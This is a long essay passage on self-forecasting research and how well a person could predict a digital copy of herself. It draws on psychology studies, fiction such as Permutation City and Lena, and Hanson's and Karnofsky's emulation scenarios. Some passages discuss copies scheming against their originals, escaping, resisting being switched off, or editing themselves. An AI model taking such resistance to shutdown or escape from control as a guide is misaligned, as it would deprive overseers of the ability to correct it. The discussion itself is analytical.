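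People predict their feelings on ordinary days more accurately. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, followed 209 people for a week and asked them each evening to predict their feelings for the next day on scales from 0 to 100. Participants overestimated their good feelings by two or three points. They overestimated their bad feelings by about six points compared with ratings they made during the day, but did not overestimate them compared with how they remembered the day that evening.

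Moeck and colleagues also asked 69 people each morning for two weeks to name the event they were least looking forward to. On a scale from 1 to 5, the negative feelings they predicted averaged 1.86, and those they later reported averaged 1.71. They could tell which events would be worse than usual. *Affective forecasting*, the Happier Lives Institute's review of this research, reports that people are very good at predicting whether something will feel good or bad.

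Self-forecasts probably have a worse reputation than they deserve, because researchers tend to look for mistakes. According to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, 66 percent of the articles in two meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others) focused on inaccuracy. An experiment showing that people correctly predict they will dislike a parking fine would be hard to publish. The 73 percent error rate in Amsterdam applies to a situation that the researchers built because they expected people to misjudge it, so it doesn't mean that the lawyer is wrong about herself 73 percent of the time.

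### Calm people predicting frightened ones

In many of these forecasts, the forecasters were comfortable and the people in the situation weren't. The economist George Loewenstein calls the resulting error a hot-cold empathy gap. People in a "cold" state, meaning calm, fed and free of pain, underestimate how much fear, hunger or pain would change what they want. The error also occurs in the other direction, as when a hungry shopper buys too much food for next week.

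In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered office workers a free snack for the following week. Some were choosing for late afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. In this group, 78 percent of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar, compared with 56 percent of those who had just eaten. They were all choosing for the same time of day, so the difference came from how hungry they were when asked.

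Pain can reverse a preference for a few hours. In a small study from 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women about anaesthesia. A month before giving birth, they generally wanted to avoid it. During active labour many wanted it, and a month later they again preferred to avoid it. Even women who had given birth before changed their minds. Having experienced a strong feeling before doesn't seem to be enough for a person to predict well, while calm, how they will behave when they feel it again.

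Fear matters most for the lawyer. In 2012, Leaf Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated how willing they would be to give an embarrassing public performance for money. People whom the researchers first frightened or angered were less willing to sign up for a performance that was still far off. Seeing the situation in Kawakami's video didn't improve forecasts, but this experiment put people in a state closer to the real one. The lawyer may give the partner a more accurate forecast just after a client has shouted at her.

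She should apply this correction to her copy if the engineers have modelled her fear accurately, because the copy will then be as frightened as she would be and is likely to show less courage than she feels in a quiet office. If they have made its fear too weak, the copy may do what she predicted while calm.

### Being right on average and knowing who will do what

A group's forecasts can be badly wrong on average and still help identify who will act, so researchers measure bias and discrimination separately. Bias is the average forecast minus the average behaviour, which for the daffodils was 83 − 43 = 40 percentage points. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate people who will act from people who won't, and researchers usually measure it with a correlation.

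In four experiments published in 2006, Epley and Dunning compared people's forecasts of their own behaviour with their forecasts of other people's. Self-forecasts were more biased but better at discrimination, which means distinguishing people who would act a certain way from people who would not. A lawyer may overestimate her courage, as people generally do, and still be right that she is braver than a colleague.

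This advantage can disappear when the other person knows a little about her. In one of the voting studies that Dunning reviews, people's forecasts about themselves correlated at 0.51 with whether they voted, while forecasts by strangers who had read five facts about them correlated at 0.48. People who know the person well sometimes predict better than she does. For example, roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last more accurately than the student did.

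Bias limits how often individual forecasts can be right, however good the discrimination is. Of 100 students, 83 say they will buy a daffodil and 43 buy one. At best, all 43 buyers are among the 83, so 43 students correctly say yes and 17 correctly say no, for a total of 60 correct forecasts. Someone who knew nothing about the students would get 57 right by predicting that nobody would buy one.

In the best case, every student who bought had said yes. A student who says yes then has only a 43/83, or 52 percent, chance of buying, and one who says no never buys. When yes is the flattering answer, a no is therefore much more reliable than a yes. If the lawyer admits that she would probably help hide the mistake, the partner should believe her.

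### Habits and firm intentions

People predict their own behaviour much better when they have a definite intention and the power to carry it out. In 2002, Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 422 studies with about 82,000 people and found a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour. If half of a group intends to do something and half of the group does it, that correlation means predictions based on intentions are right about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

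Here too, a no was more reliable than a yes. Sheeran examined studies of health behaviours such as exercise and cancer screening. Typically, 53 percent of people who intended to act did so, while 93 percent of those who didn't intend to act did not. People whose intentions stay the same follow them more often than people whose intentions keep changing, so the partner could ask the lawyer again in a month.

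Intentions predict behaviour partly because people intend to do what they already do. To separate the effect of intention from that of habit, Thomas Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in 2006 in which researchers had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, strengthening intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by only 0.36. An intention to change is therefore a weaker guide to behaviour than an intention to continue a habit. The lawyer has checked her email before breakfast every day for ten years, so she can trust her forecast that she will keep doing it more than her forecast that she will stop.

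Habits depend on their surroundings. In a 2005 study, Wendy Wood and colleagues followed students who transferred to a new university. Habits such as exercising and watching television tended to survive when the new surroundings resembled the old ones and to weaken when they didn't. Forecasts based on habit are the ones people can trust most about themselves, but they may be among the first to fail for a copy. Even if its habits were copied perfectly, the copy may have no kitchen, bedside phone or breakfast to set them off.

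### Asking friends and looking at records

The psychologist Simine Vazire argues in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) that people are better judges of their own inner traits, such as anxiety, while those who know them well are better judges of their visible behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are. She tested this in 2010 by comparing how 165 students did on laboratory tasks with ratings from the students themselves, their friends and strangers. The students were the best judges of their own anxiety, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity.

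The partner should therefore ask the lawyer what would frighten her copy, and ask her colleagues what the copy would do when frightened. They have seen how she behaves in meetings with bullying clients, and they have less reason than she does to remember her behaviour favourably.

Before asking anyone, though, he should look for a base rate, meaning how often people in general have behaved this way in a similar situation. It should come from records of behaviour if possible, because guesses can be far off, as those of Milgram's psychiatrists were. He can then adjust it for what he knows about the lawyer.

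The Amsterdam experiment shows how much weight her own forecast deserves. About 23.5 percent of students refused or reported the experimenter, and 96.4 percent of forecasters said they would. Even if everyone who resisted would have predicted it, the chance that a person who says she will resist really does is at most

0.235 / 0.964 = 0.244.

Her assurance raises the estimate from 23.5 percent to 24.4 percent at best. It is almost worthless because nearly everyone gives the same assurance.

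Something that fewer people can say about themselves would be more useful. Imagine that 40 percent of people who resist have refused an improper order before, compared with 5 percent of people who comply. If the lawyer has refused one, the chance that she would resist is

(0.235 × 0.40) / (0.235 × 0.40 + 0.765 × 0.05) = 0.71.

The 40 and 5 percent are invented, but they show why the partner should ask what she has done before rather than what kind of person she is. She should also mention the times she went along with something, which are easier to forget.

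Choosing the right base rate is harder. Obedience was 65 percent in Milgram's first experiment, 76.5 percent in the letter-writing experiment and 30 percent in the one with insults. A partner who picks the wrong one could be off by more than 40 percentage points before he considers the lawyer. These figures also all come from people with bodies who could walk out of the room. Nobody will have a base rate for copies until some emulations exist, so the partner has to use the human figures and widen his margin of error.

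### Which mistakes the copy would inherit

An accurate copy would share the lawyer's mistaken beliefs about herself, including too high an opinion of her courage. If ten fresh copies all told the firm that they would never hide a mistake, that would be no stronger evidence than hearing it once from the lawyer.

Once a copy has given in to a partner, though, it has evidence about itself that its original lacks, and it may predict its next decision better than she can. But people can ignore such evidence for a long time. The bridge players Simons studied in *Unskilled and optimistic* knew quite well how they ranked against one another, yet they kept predicting better results than they got, despite regular feedback.

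The forecaster can also make mistakes that the copy does not share. She may have misread her partner's question, wanted to impress him, or answered after a good lunch. The copy may remember the lunch, but it will no longer feel the effects by midnight. Her partner can reduce these errors by asking her again on a worse day, in different words, and having her send a written answer to someone who has no say in her pay.

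It is harder to tell whether her overestimates of feeling would also be wrong for her copy. If she expects to brood for months over a humiliation, she is probably wrong about herself, because other clients, dinners and a holiday would distract her. Her copy will forget it as quickly only if it has something else to think about, and the firm may have it working for the same client every day.

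## What changes when the copy learns that it is a copy

The firm may tell the lawyer's copy that it is a copy, or the copy may work this out when it tries to phone home. It will then have at least one thing to think about that the lawyer never has.

Some forecasts stay the same when the copy learns that it is a copy. For example, it will still spot the flaw in a contract. But if the partner wants to know whether it will work without pay, or accept being switched off in the evening, premise 3 requires the lawyer to imagine the situation as the copy experiences it, including finding out that somebody else is going home to her husband.

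### A man who ordered a copy and woke up as it

In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes a customer who gets this wrong. The customer is already an emulation, living much as people do today, and he has a report due. He hires a company to make a temporary copy of him for a day, half listens to its explanation, and goes to bed. He wakes up alone in a nice hotel room, joins a video call and sees himself. The man on the screen asks him to write the first half of the report.

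The customer protests that he wanted to make a copy, not to be one. The other man consults the company's notes and replies that they will have dinner tonight with their favourite people. Then the copy will go to sleep, and tomorrow someone with his body, mind and friends will wake up, missing only the memory of today. The other man asks how that is different from an ordinary night. If the copy refuses to work, he will spend the day in the hotel room and the few blocks around it, without the dinner. He will still go to sleep, and they will miss the deadline.

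Karnofsky thinks some people would agree at this point. For those who wouldn't, the notes contain a better offer, which lets the copy retire after the job and live on at a slow speed among other retired copies. The customer doesn't want to move. When the other man reminds him that the company explained all this, the customer replies, "I guess I just pictured myself as the permanent one." The last offer lets him stay at normal speed as a sort of identical twin, but then neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again. Karnofsky leaves the choice to the reader.

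The customer may never have put his forecast into words, but he paid for a copy because he expected it to write half a report. He had good reason to expect this, because the copy had all his dispositions, he knew that he worked hard before deadlines, and only a night had passed. He pictured the work correctly but wrongly imagined going on with his life afterwards, because every working day he could remember had ended that way.

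Both men want the deadline met and want to see their family tomorrow. The man on the screen can have both, but the man in the hotel room can only if he accepts that the other man's tomorrow is his own. If they changed places, each would presumably say what the other says now.

Wishes that contain the word "I" cause this trouble. Philosophers call such words indexical, because what they refer to depends on who is using them. If the lawyer wants her client to win, her copy wants the same thing. But if they both think "I want to be at home on Sunday", each wants to be there herself, and only one of them can take the lawyer's place. A more accurate copy won't help, because it will have the conflicting wish in a more exact form. She can check for this problem by replacing "I" in the partner's question with a name and seeing whether the answer changes.

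Karnofsky's other sketch is about Alice, whose brain a clinic slices up to scan it. She wakes on a mountainside without her back pain and has no regrets. She fears death because nobody like her would be left, her plans would come to nothing and her friends would lose her, and none of that has happened. None of it will happen to the man in the hotel room either, because the other man will carry on his life, but he is frightened anyway. Unlike him, Alice never had to test her view while a second version of her existed.

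### A death or a forgotten evening

In his 2017 TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares a short-lived copy to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party that will keep her from remembering it. Late in the evening, she might think she is about to die, because the person who wakes up tomorrow won't remember any of this. Or she might think she will go on tomorrow and just won't remember tonight. A copy that exists for one task can likewise see itself as a new creature with a horribly short life, or as part of a larger creature that will forget this part.

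Hanson predicts that emulations will take the second attitude, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along." In the economy imagined in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. Hanson expects emulations to see a spur's end as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death. But the lawyer's copy would have to adopt this attitude by itself on its first morning, whereas Hanson is forecasting a whole society in which selection has favoured minds that don't object to short lives and everyone has got used to spurs.

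Her philosophical opinions may not help her predict which attitude she would have. A reader in *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces* recommends a study in which Shaun Nichols and his colleagues compared attitudes to death among Westerners, Hindus and Buddhists. Tibetan monks feared death most, even though they denied most firmly that a person has a lasting self. Similarly, a lawyer who says that personal identity is an illusion may still have a copy that begs not to be switched off.

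Her past reactions are better evidence, but they come from easier cases. Many patients calmly accept a sedative that will keep them from remembering a medical procedure. They know they will go home afterwards, whereas a copy knows that the original is already home and has had different experiences that day.

Even a lot of experience of being copied might not teach her. Hanson describes an emulated plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years. But each day a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job, and only one of them went on to the next day. If he worked every day, the copies did about 7.3 million jobs, of which he remembers 7,300. He remembers only the jobs done by the copies that went on, so if someone asked him whether being a temporary copy is frightening, he would probably say that it has never bothered him.

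### Two stories about consent

Novelists have imagined originals who badly misjudge what their copies will agree to. Their stories can describe the mistake in enough detail for a reader to recognise it, but they can't show how often it would happen.

Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) opens with Paul Durham waking as the fifth Copy of himself, made for research that the original Durham wants to carry out. The first four Copies shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of waking. Durham prepared carefully for the fifth, expecting to panic and feel regret, and then to accept his situation. The Copy does panic and feel regret, but then he looks for the exit instead.

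The Copy works out what was wrong with his preparation. When he imagined life as a Copy, he thought he was practising being content with another man's freedom, but he was secretly comforted by knowing that he would also still be outside the simulation, with nothing to fear.

Durham also had a record to consult. Someone who started with no idea how likely his Copies were to stay, and then learned that none of the first four had, could use the formula from Dawes's argument about sampling and put the chance that the fifth would stay at

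(0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/6.

The earlier Copies had warned Durham, but he trusted his own resolve instead. He couldn't accept that they knew his mind better than he did.

The Copy pulls the release lever and it comes off in his hand. He finds a note with it from the original, who did some soul-searching the night after the scan and then had the exit disabled. The original is confident that the Copy will accept this with dignity. At first the Copy can't believe the original did this, because he himself would never have gone ahead without a way out. So the Copy has mispredicted the original, too. They share every memory up to the scan, but the Copy didn't experience the following night, when the original thought about the Copy's future knowing that he wouldn't live it himself.

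In the end, the Copy offers to cooperate as an equal partner, and the original agrees at once. Because the Copy has no way to leave, his cooperation is little evidence of what he would have chosen with a working lever, although Durham could take it as proof that he was right about himself.

Egan's Copies usually come from people who are old or dying, and 15 percent of those Copies decide they can't go on. Every Copy of a young, healthy person who is still alive outside the simulation makes the same decision. Egan invented the numbers, but they fit the difference between Alice and the man in the hotel room. Waking up as software may be much easier to bear when nobody else is living your old life.

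*Lena* (2021), a short story by qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first human brain scan that runs properly on a computer. Miguel Acevedo agreed to the scan, but other people then copied it without his permission, and he came to want every copy deleted. The copies still wake up cheerful and ready to help, because Acevedo was scanned before anyone knew what happened to emulations. Operators tell them a false date to keep them that way. People scanned later knew more, and most of their copies wake up terrified.

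Acevedo would have correctly predicted that his copy would be keen to help, but he would have been predicting its response to a situation it only believed it was in. Employers in the story also have a nasty incentive to copy the people who have thought least about becoming a copy, since their copies are the most willing.

In the discussion thread *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a reader points out that qntm later wrote a post called *"Lena" isn't about uploading*, and reads the story as a parable about slavery and labour rights. The same reader finds it odd that operators win each copy's cooperation afresh instead of doing so once and saving the result. A real firm probably would save it. It could wake the lawyer's copy fifty times, save its state from a time when it agreed, and start from that state every day. Her forecast of how the copy would take the news would then matter much less than how many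 times the firm was willing to try.

### Whether the copy would care about its original

Durham's Copy hates him within minutes, but the 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. The post calls this claim weak upload sufficiency and uses it to argue that a more capable mind can stay on the side of a less capable one.

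The author argues mainly from introspection. They wouldn't exploit an emulation of themselves, and don't think that, as the emulation, they would scheme against the original, even while running much faster. They expect to feel sentimentally attached to the other self, and already do when they imagine not knowing which of the two they will become. The two would also share aims that don't depend on who achieves them, such as protecting the same family and friends. The author avoids squashing bugs, half-seriously, as practice for being the stronger of the two.

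One exception is an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward. It might try to break out and steal the original's life, which it would see as taking back its own. Torture could also turn almost any copy against its original, as could running it 10,000 times faster than its surroundings until it went insane. The author thinks any competent scheme would avoid such treatment.

One commenter doubts that the attachment would last, because their own values have changed in ten years and a copy running faster would change sooner. Slow change of this kind is a problem for premise 4. The author replies that people usually endorse such changes, and that it is hard to imagine hating one's younger self enough to let him be killed. The commenter responds that people naturally approve of the values they have now, and that their self centuries from now might be horrifying.

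The younger self is also a poor comparison because he doesn't want anything, whereas the original is living in your flat and drawing your salary. A better comparison might be a twin who got the house. Most people in that position still wouldn't want their twin dead, so the forecast holds to that extent. But the partner can't learn much from it, because the lawyer's copy might want her to live to ninety and still refuse to give up one night for her.

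Another commenter asks about people who want to be powerful or clever themselves, and wouldn't be satisfied if a copy were. The author had already partly conceded this point, noting that some values refer to the person who holds them and have to be "re-centered" on the emulation, which can fail. The author's example is wanting to solve maths problems oneself for the next ten thousand years, rather than merely wanting someone to solve them. An original and a copy who both want that may compete for the same computer.

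A third commenter worries that people would run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them. The claim about typical copies could still hold, but it would have more exceptions. To predict that her copy will be fond of her, the lawyer also has to predict how she and the firm will treat it. Being sure of this may not be enough, since Durham was sure he would never take away the exit.

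### Finding out that one is hypothetical

In Christiano's proposal, the reflections of H, a modelled person with an infinitely powerful computer, define a machine's goal. H would soon infer from having such a computer that it was part of a thought experiment. In an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano said that if he discovered he was in a clearly hypothetical situation, his views about the moral relevance of people in hypotheticals would change.

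If learning that it is a copy leads H to decide that hypothetical people matter, H may refuse to simulate a world in which the machine might hurt them, and then it can't check how the machine behaves. Someone who predicts H's verdict by consulting their present values would miss this, because the change comes from being in H's situation.

Christiano foresaw that he would think differently as a copy, so why doesn't he think differently now? If H would change its mind because it had learned something about hypothetical people that he doesn't know, he should adopt its opinion today. If H would change its mind only because it had become one of them, he might attribute the change to self-interest. It is hard to tell in advance which reason would apply. The lawyer may believe that nobody owes wages to software, and her copy may disagree by the next morning, with arguments that she can't dismiss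 just because it would profit from them.

### Promises made before the scan

The man on the screen tells the copy in the hotel room, "We signed up for this!" The copy remembers signing up, but he may or may not feel bound by the agreement, just as DigiDave may or may not feel bound by Dave's promises. He also has an unusually easy way out.

Suppose the lawyer promises herself that whichever of them wakes up as the copy will do the night's work. If the copy thinks it is the lawyer, it can reason that she made the promise to herself and so can release herself from it. If it thinks it is somebody new, it can reason that it never promised anything. The original may object that she hasn't released anyone, but she is asleep while the copy decides whether to read the contract.

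A promise to the firm is harder for the lawyer to escape, because only the firm can release her from it, so a copy that thinks it is the lawyer owes the firm a night's work. The partner should therefore have the lawyer make the promise to him, and ask her before the scan whether she thinks a copy would be her. Even then, a copy that felt bound could object that the lawyer hadn't understood what she was agreeing to. Similarly, a hospital can't rely on a consent form signed by a patient who thought the surgeon would be operating on someone else.

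The best evidence about whether the copy would keep its word is how she treats promises that turn out to be much harder to keep than she expected. Suppose she agreed in March to host her brother-in-law's fiftieth birthday, found in September that it fell in the middle of a trial, and hosted it anyway. Her copy may well work through the night too, while resenting her for it.

Karnofsky's company makes offers that give the copy reasons to work whether or not it feels bound by the promise. But each time the copy refuses, the company makes a better offer, from dinner to retirement to a full life at normal speed. The customer had to discover this because he hadn't been listening to the company's explanation. A copy of someone who had studied the explanation would wake up already knowing that it could hold out for retirement.

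### Rehearsing both positions

Karnofsky made his customer inattentive to keep the sketch vivid, but he thinks most people would imagine the conversation before deciding, ideally with help from the company. The lawyer could spend an evening imagining herself in the hotel room and then as the woman on the screen. She doesn't need to work out her chance of waking up in the hotel, which philosophers would dispute, because she is predicting what the copy will do, and the copy will certainly be there. If she orders nine temporary copies, ten people will remember this evening, and picturing herself as the permanent one prepares her to understand only one of them.

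This would have been enough to correct the customer, who had never considered the hotel room. Durham had considered it at length, but he couldn't imagine it without the comfort of knowing that he would also stay outside. The lawyer will have the same trouble. She can at least rehearse before the scan and decide then what pay, company and means of escape the copy will have. At that point she still has some reason to care about both positions, but by the following night she will know that she is the one outside.

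Emulations might have a better method. Hanson notes that a new copy running at the same speed as its original might need someone to tell it that it is the copy. An original who was already an emulation could not tell either. The company could therefore put the permanent customer in the hotel room, tell him he was the temporary one, and let him believe it until bedtime. Unlike the plumber, he would later remember a day he had expected to be his last. His behaviour that day would be much better evidence of how his next copy would behave than anything he had imagined.

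The lawyer can't do this before her first copy, because she has a body and would know that nobody had emulated her. Customers who could do it would have to agree to the deception in advance. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations they can't tell from reality, but he also expects those in unusual situations to suspect a simulation and to be especially loyal because of it. Once such drills were common, a real temporary copy might write its half of the report mainly because it hoped to be the permanent one.

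## Situations that no human has lived through

Suppose the lawyer's firm has old contracts that would take her a hundred years to check, and it wants one copy to read them all so that a single mind remembers every clause. The engineers offer to run the copy a thousand times faster than a living brain. It will live through 333 days while the lawyer sleeps for eight hours, and it will finish the contracts in about five weeks. If it calls her with a question and she thinks for one minute before answering, it will wait nearly 17 hours.

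The lawyer's copy may have no body, and it will have nobody to talk to unless the firm runs simulated colleagues at the same speed. If the firm lets it change its own settings, it can switch off boredom immediately. The lawyer may be unable to imagine such a life, whereas the customer who woke up in the hotel could have imagined his situation but neglected to. She also has to predict what a hundred years of it would do to her.

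### Experiences that can't be imagined beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) that people can't judge some experiences in advance. Her main example is having a first child. She begins with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything science can teach about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what red looks like.

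Paul adds that Mary, while still in the room, doesn't know whether seeing red will delight or frighten her, so she can't tell which desires and dispositions it will give her. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they can learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Having a first child is usually both. A woman who tries to decide whether to have a child by imagining motherhood can't imagine it accurately, and she may want different things once she is a mother. Paul concludes that choosing on this basis isn't rational, whichever option she chooses.

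The lawyer is predicting behaviour, which doesn't always require knowing how an experience feels. Mary can predict that she will stop at a red light once she is told which lamp is red. But she can't tell by introspection whether she will paint her bedroom red, because that depends on a taste she hasn't acquired yet. Likewise, the lawyer can predict that a copy without a stomach will skip lunch, but will find it much harder to predict whether the copy will still care about its clients after ten years without eating.

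In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) accepts that science may be able to tell people how they are likely to respond to an experience, even if it can't teach them what the experience is like. She imagines telling a blind man that green will be his favourite colour if he gains sight. He still wouldn't know what green looks like, but he could predict that he would buy green shirts. Such a prediction depends on studies of people who have gained sight, and nobody can study simulated copies yet.

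Several philosophers think Paul underrates what people can work out from past experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that parents lose sleep and money, which many graduate students have also experienced. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good enough imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood.

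The lawyer can also extrapolate from her experience of working alone and waiting for slow replies. But she may have enjoyed a quiet weekend because it ended on Monday, and she can't find out what the more than 5,200 weekends in a century would be like by multiplying her enjoyment of one. Paul answers Harman that someone with close enough experience has already been through the transformation. On that view, whether an experience is transformative depends on who is having it.

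Nomy Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations, which leave out details. For example, most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. If missing details are the problem, the engineers could help the lawyer by giving her a long list of them. Jenann Ismael's *Experience Transformation and Imagination* also discusses training people to imagine themselves in new situations. Paul agrees that people can improve at this but doubts they can get very far. She suggests that anyone who disagrees should try telling a Vietnam veteran that they know what the war was like from seeing a film.

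Others argue that evidence can take the place of imagination. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, call Paul's argument fallacious. In their example, everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, so it would be rational to look. Richard Pettigrew proposes using evidence to deal with changing desires too, by finding out how often an experience changes other people's preferences and weighting each possible future self accordingly. Sato and Ota (2024), in *マインド・アップローディングを選ぶことは合理的か* ("Is it rational to choose mind uploading?"), think people may be able to choose uploading rationally even if the experience is transformative.

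Paul objects that people who rely on others' reports aren't choosing based on what the experience is like, and that they should assign its value themselves if the choice is to be authentically theirs. That may matter to the lawyer if she is deciding whether to be scanned, but the partner only wants an accurate forecast. Sarah Moss makes a point that should worry him more, which is that even if half of all women call childbirth miraculous, a particular woman can't rely on that figure unless she knows she isn't in some group for whom it is much lower. The first few copies might be such a group, because ordinary people rarely volunteer to be first.

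### Without a body or company

People with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, come closest to living without a body. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed members of a French patients' association. Of 65 people, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Only about half of those invited took part, and unhappy people may have been less likely to reply. Still, many healthy people would have expected most of them to be unhappy.

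These patients could still see, hear and feel. In the early 1950s, researchers at McGill University in Montreal paid male students to lie on a bed wearing goggles that let in only blurred light and cuffs that kept them from touching things. The pay was more than twice what the students could normally earn, but few stayed longer than two or three days, and some began seeing things that weren't there. An emulation that receives no input might fare at least as badly, so the engineers would be wise to provide some.

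People can wrongly predict how they will act during even a short time with nothing to do. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues gave people a mild electric shock and asked whether they would pay to avoid another. They left 42 of those who said yes alone in a room for 15 minutes with only their thoughts and a button that delivered the shock. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed it. Some may have been curious rather than desperate, but their earlier answer was a poor predictor of what they did.

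Solitary confinement provides evidence about much longer periods. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, reviewed 13 studies covering 382,440 prisoners, about 23 percent of whom had spent time in solitary. They could combine the psychological results of five studies, covering 4,517 prisoners. Prisoners who had been in solitary had symptoms 0.45 standard deviations worse than those who had not. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prisoner from solitary had worse symptoms than about 67 percent of the others. In one large study, prisoners who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely as others to die by suicide within a year of release, after the researchers adjusted for many differences between the groups.

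In *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation*, O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues (2011) expected prisoners in segregation to get worse over time. They tested 270 men in Colorado about every three months for a year. Some spent around 23 hours a day in single cells, while others lived in ordinary prisons or a prison for people with severe mental illness. However, all the groups improved at first, mostly between the first two tests. Over the year, 20 percent of the men improved and 7 percent got worse.

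One of the researchers discusses the study's weaknesses in the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017). The first test came an average of 30 days after segregation began, so it could have missed early harm. Some men also moved between the groups. Colorado rewarded good behaviour with televisions and more family visits, and the researcher advises against applying the results to harsher prisons. Luigi and colleagues used only the first three months of data from the study. Overall, the research suggests that isolation harms many prisoners but that the harm varies a lot. The evidence doesn't justify certainty that solitude would drive one's copy mad, or that it wouldn't.

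Polar staff, unlike prisoners, choose their isolation. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues interviewed 313 men and women at the end of Antarctic winters between 1994 and 1997 and found that 5.2 percent met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. These people had passed medical screening and had one another for company. The explorer Richard Byrd spent much of the winter of 1934 alone in a hut on the ice, partly to find out how good peace and quiet were. His radio messages became so odd that colleagues came to fetch him. But his stove had been poisoning him with carbon monoxide, so nobody can say how much of his trouble came from being alone.

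Simulated space missions give a closer view of a few individuals. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, followed six healthy men living in a 550-cubic-metre chamber in Moscow. All six finished without major health problems, as *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports. Two of the men showed no signs of distress, while two others, one of whom developed lasting insomnia, accounted for 85 percent of the conflicts the crew reported. The men responded very differently to the same confinement, so the lawyer couldn't tell from an average which of them her copy would resemble.

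On October 31, 2026, four volunteers left a mock Mars base in Houston after 378 days. In NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, medical officer Ellen Ellis reports that on most days she didn't feel isolated, though she thinks outsiders would find this hard to believe. She had three teammates she relied on. This resembles Paul's point about parenthood, except that the experience was better than an outsider might suppose.

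The crew also got plenty of email. Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026) describes a two-week blackout, but one member received more than 4,000 emails over the mission, or about 11 a day. NASA says a message took up to 22 minutes each way, which makes a round trip of up to 44 minutes. If a copy ran a thousand times faster, the lawyer would have to read its email and reply within 2.6 seconds to keep its wait under 44 minutes.

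### Power and control

The copy's century of contracts might give it power over other people, for example if the firm put it in charge of a thousand junior copies. Many people know the idea that power corrupts from the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, but the experimenters had coached the guards, as Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives in 2019. Philip Zimbardo had made some student volunteers guards and others prisoners, and he ended the planned two-week study after six days because guards were humiliating prisoners. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam put 15 men in a similar mock prison for the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

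Smaller experiments have fared no better. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues had people recall having power over someone or being under someone's power, then asked them to draw an E on their foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33 percent drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. Many Labs 3 repeated a test from the same paper with more than 3,000 people and found almost no effect. In 2010 Dana Carney and colleagues reported that holding an expansive pose for two minutes changed the hormones and risk-taking of 42 people. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried it with 200 people, who felt more powerful but showed no change in hormones or risk-taking.

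Research that gives people actual power is more convincing. Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and colleagues (2015) had leaders divide real money between themselves and their followers, and let them take extra at the group's expense. Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers and more options were greedier. In a second experiment with 240 people, those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. The lawyer would probably cite her honesty as the reason to trust her copy with a thousand juniors. The leaders held power over strangers for about an hour, so the experiment can't show how the copy would behave after fifty years.

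The copy might also have power over itself and its surroundings. Lottery winners have some of this freedom, and they mostly keep working. David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1,100 dollars for every 100,000 dollars won. But money can't buy direct control of one's own pleasure. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who could stimulate an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic feelings, and she used it all day, neglected her family, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access, then demanded the device back.

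Although this is only one patient, and she was ill, her case gives reason to doubt that a copy would edit itself sensibly, because each adjustment can change the mind that decides on the next one. The copy might remove its boredom to get through the contracts, then find that it no longer minds reading the same contract twice. Asking the copy how it feels may not reveal a problem. Paul imagines a world in which everyone who has had a lobotomy is content afterwards. Their contentment would help predict how the next patient will feel, but it wouldn't be a good reason to have a lobotomy.

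### How much people expect to change

People change more than they expect to, even when nobody alters their brains directly. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seemed to think they had just become who they would be for the rest of their lives.

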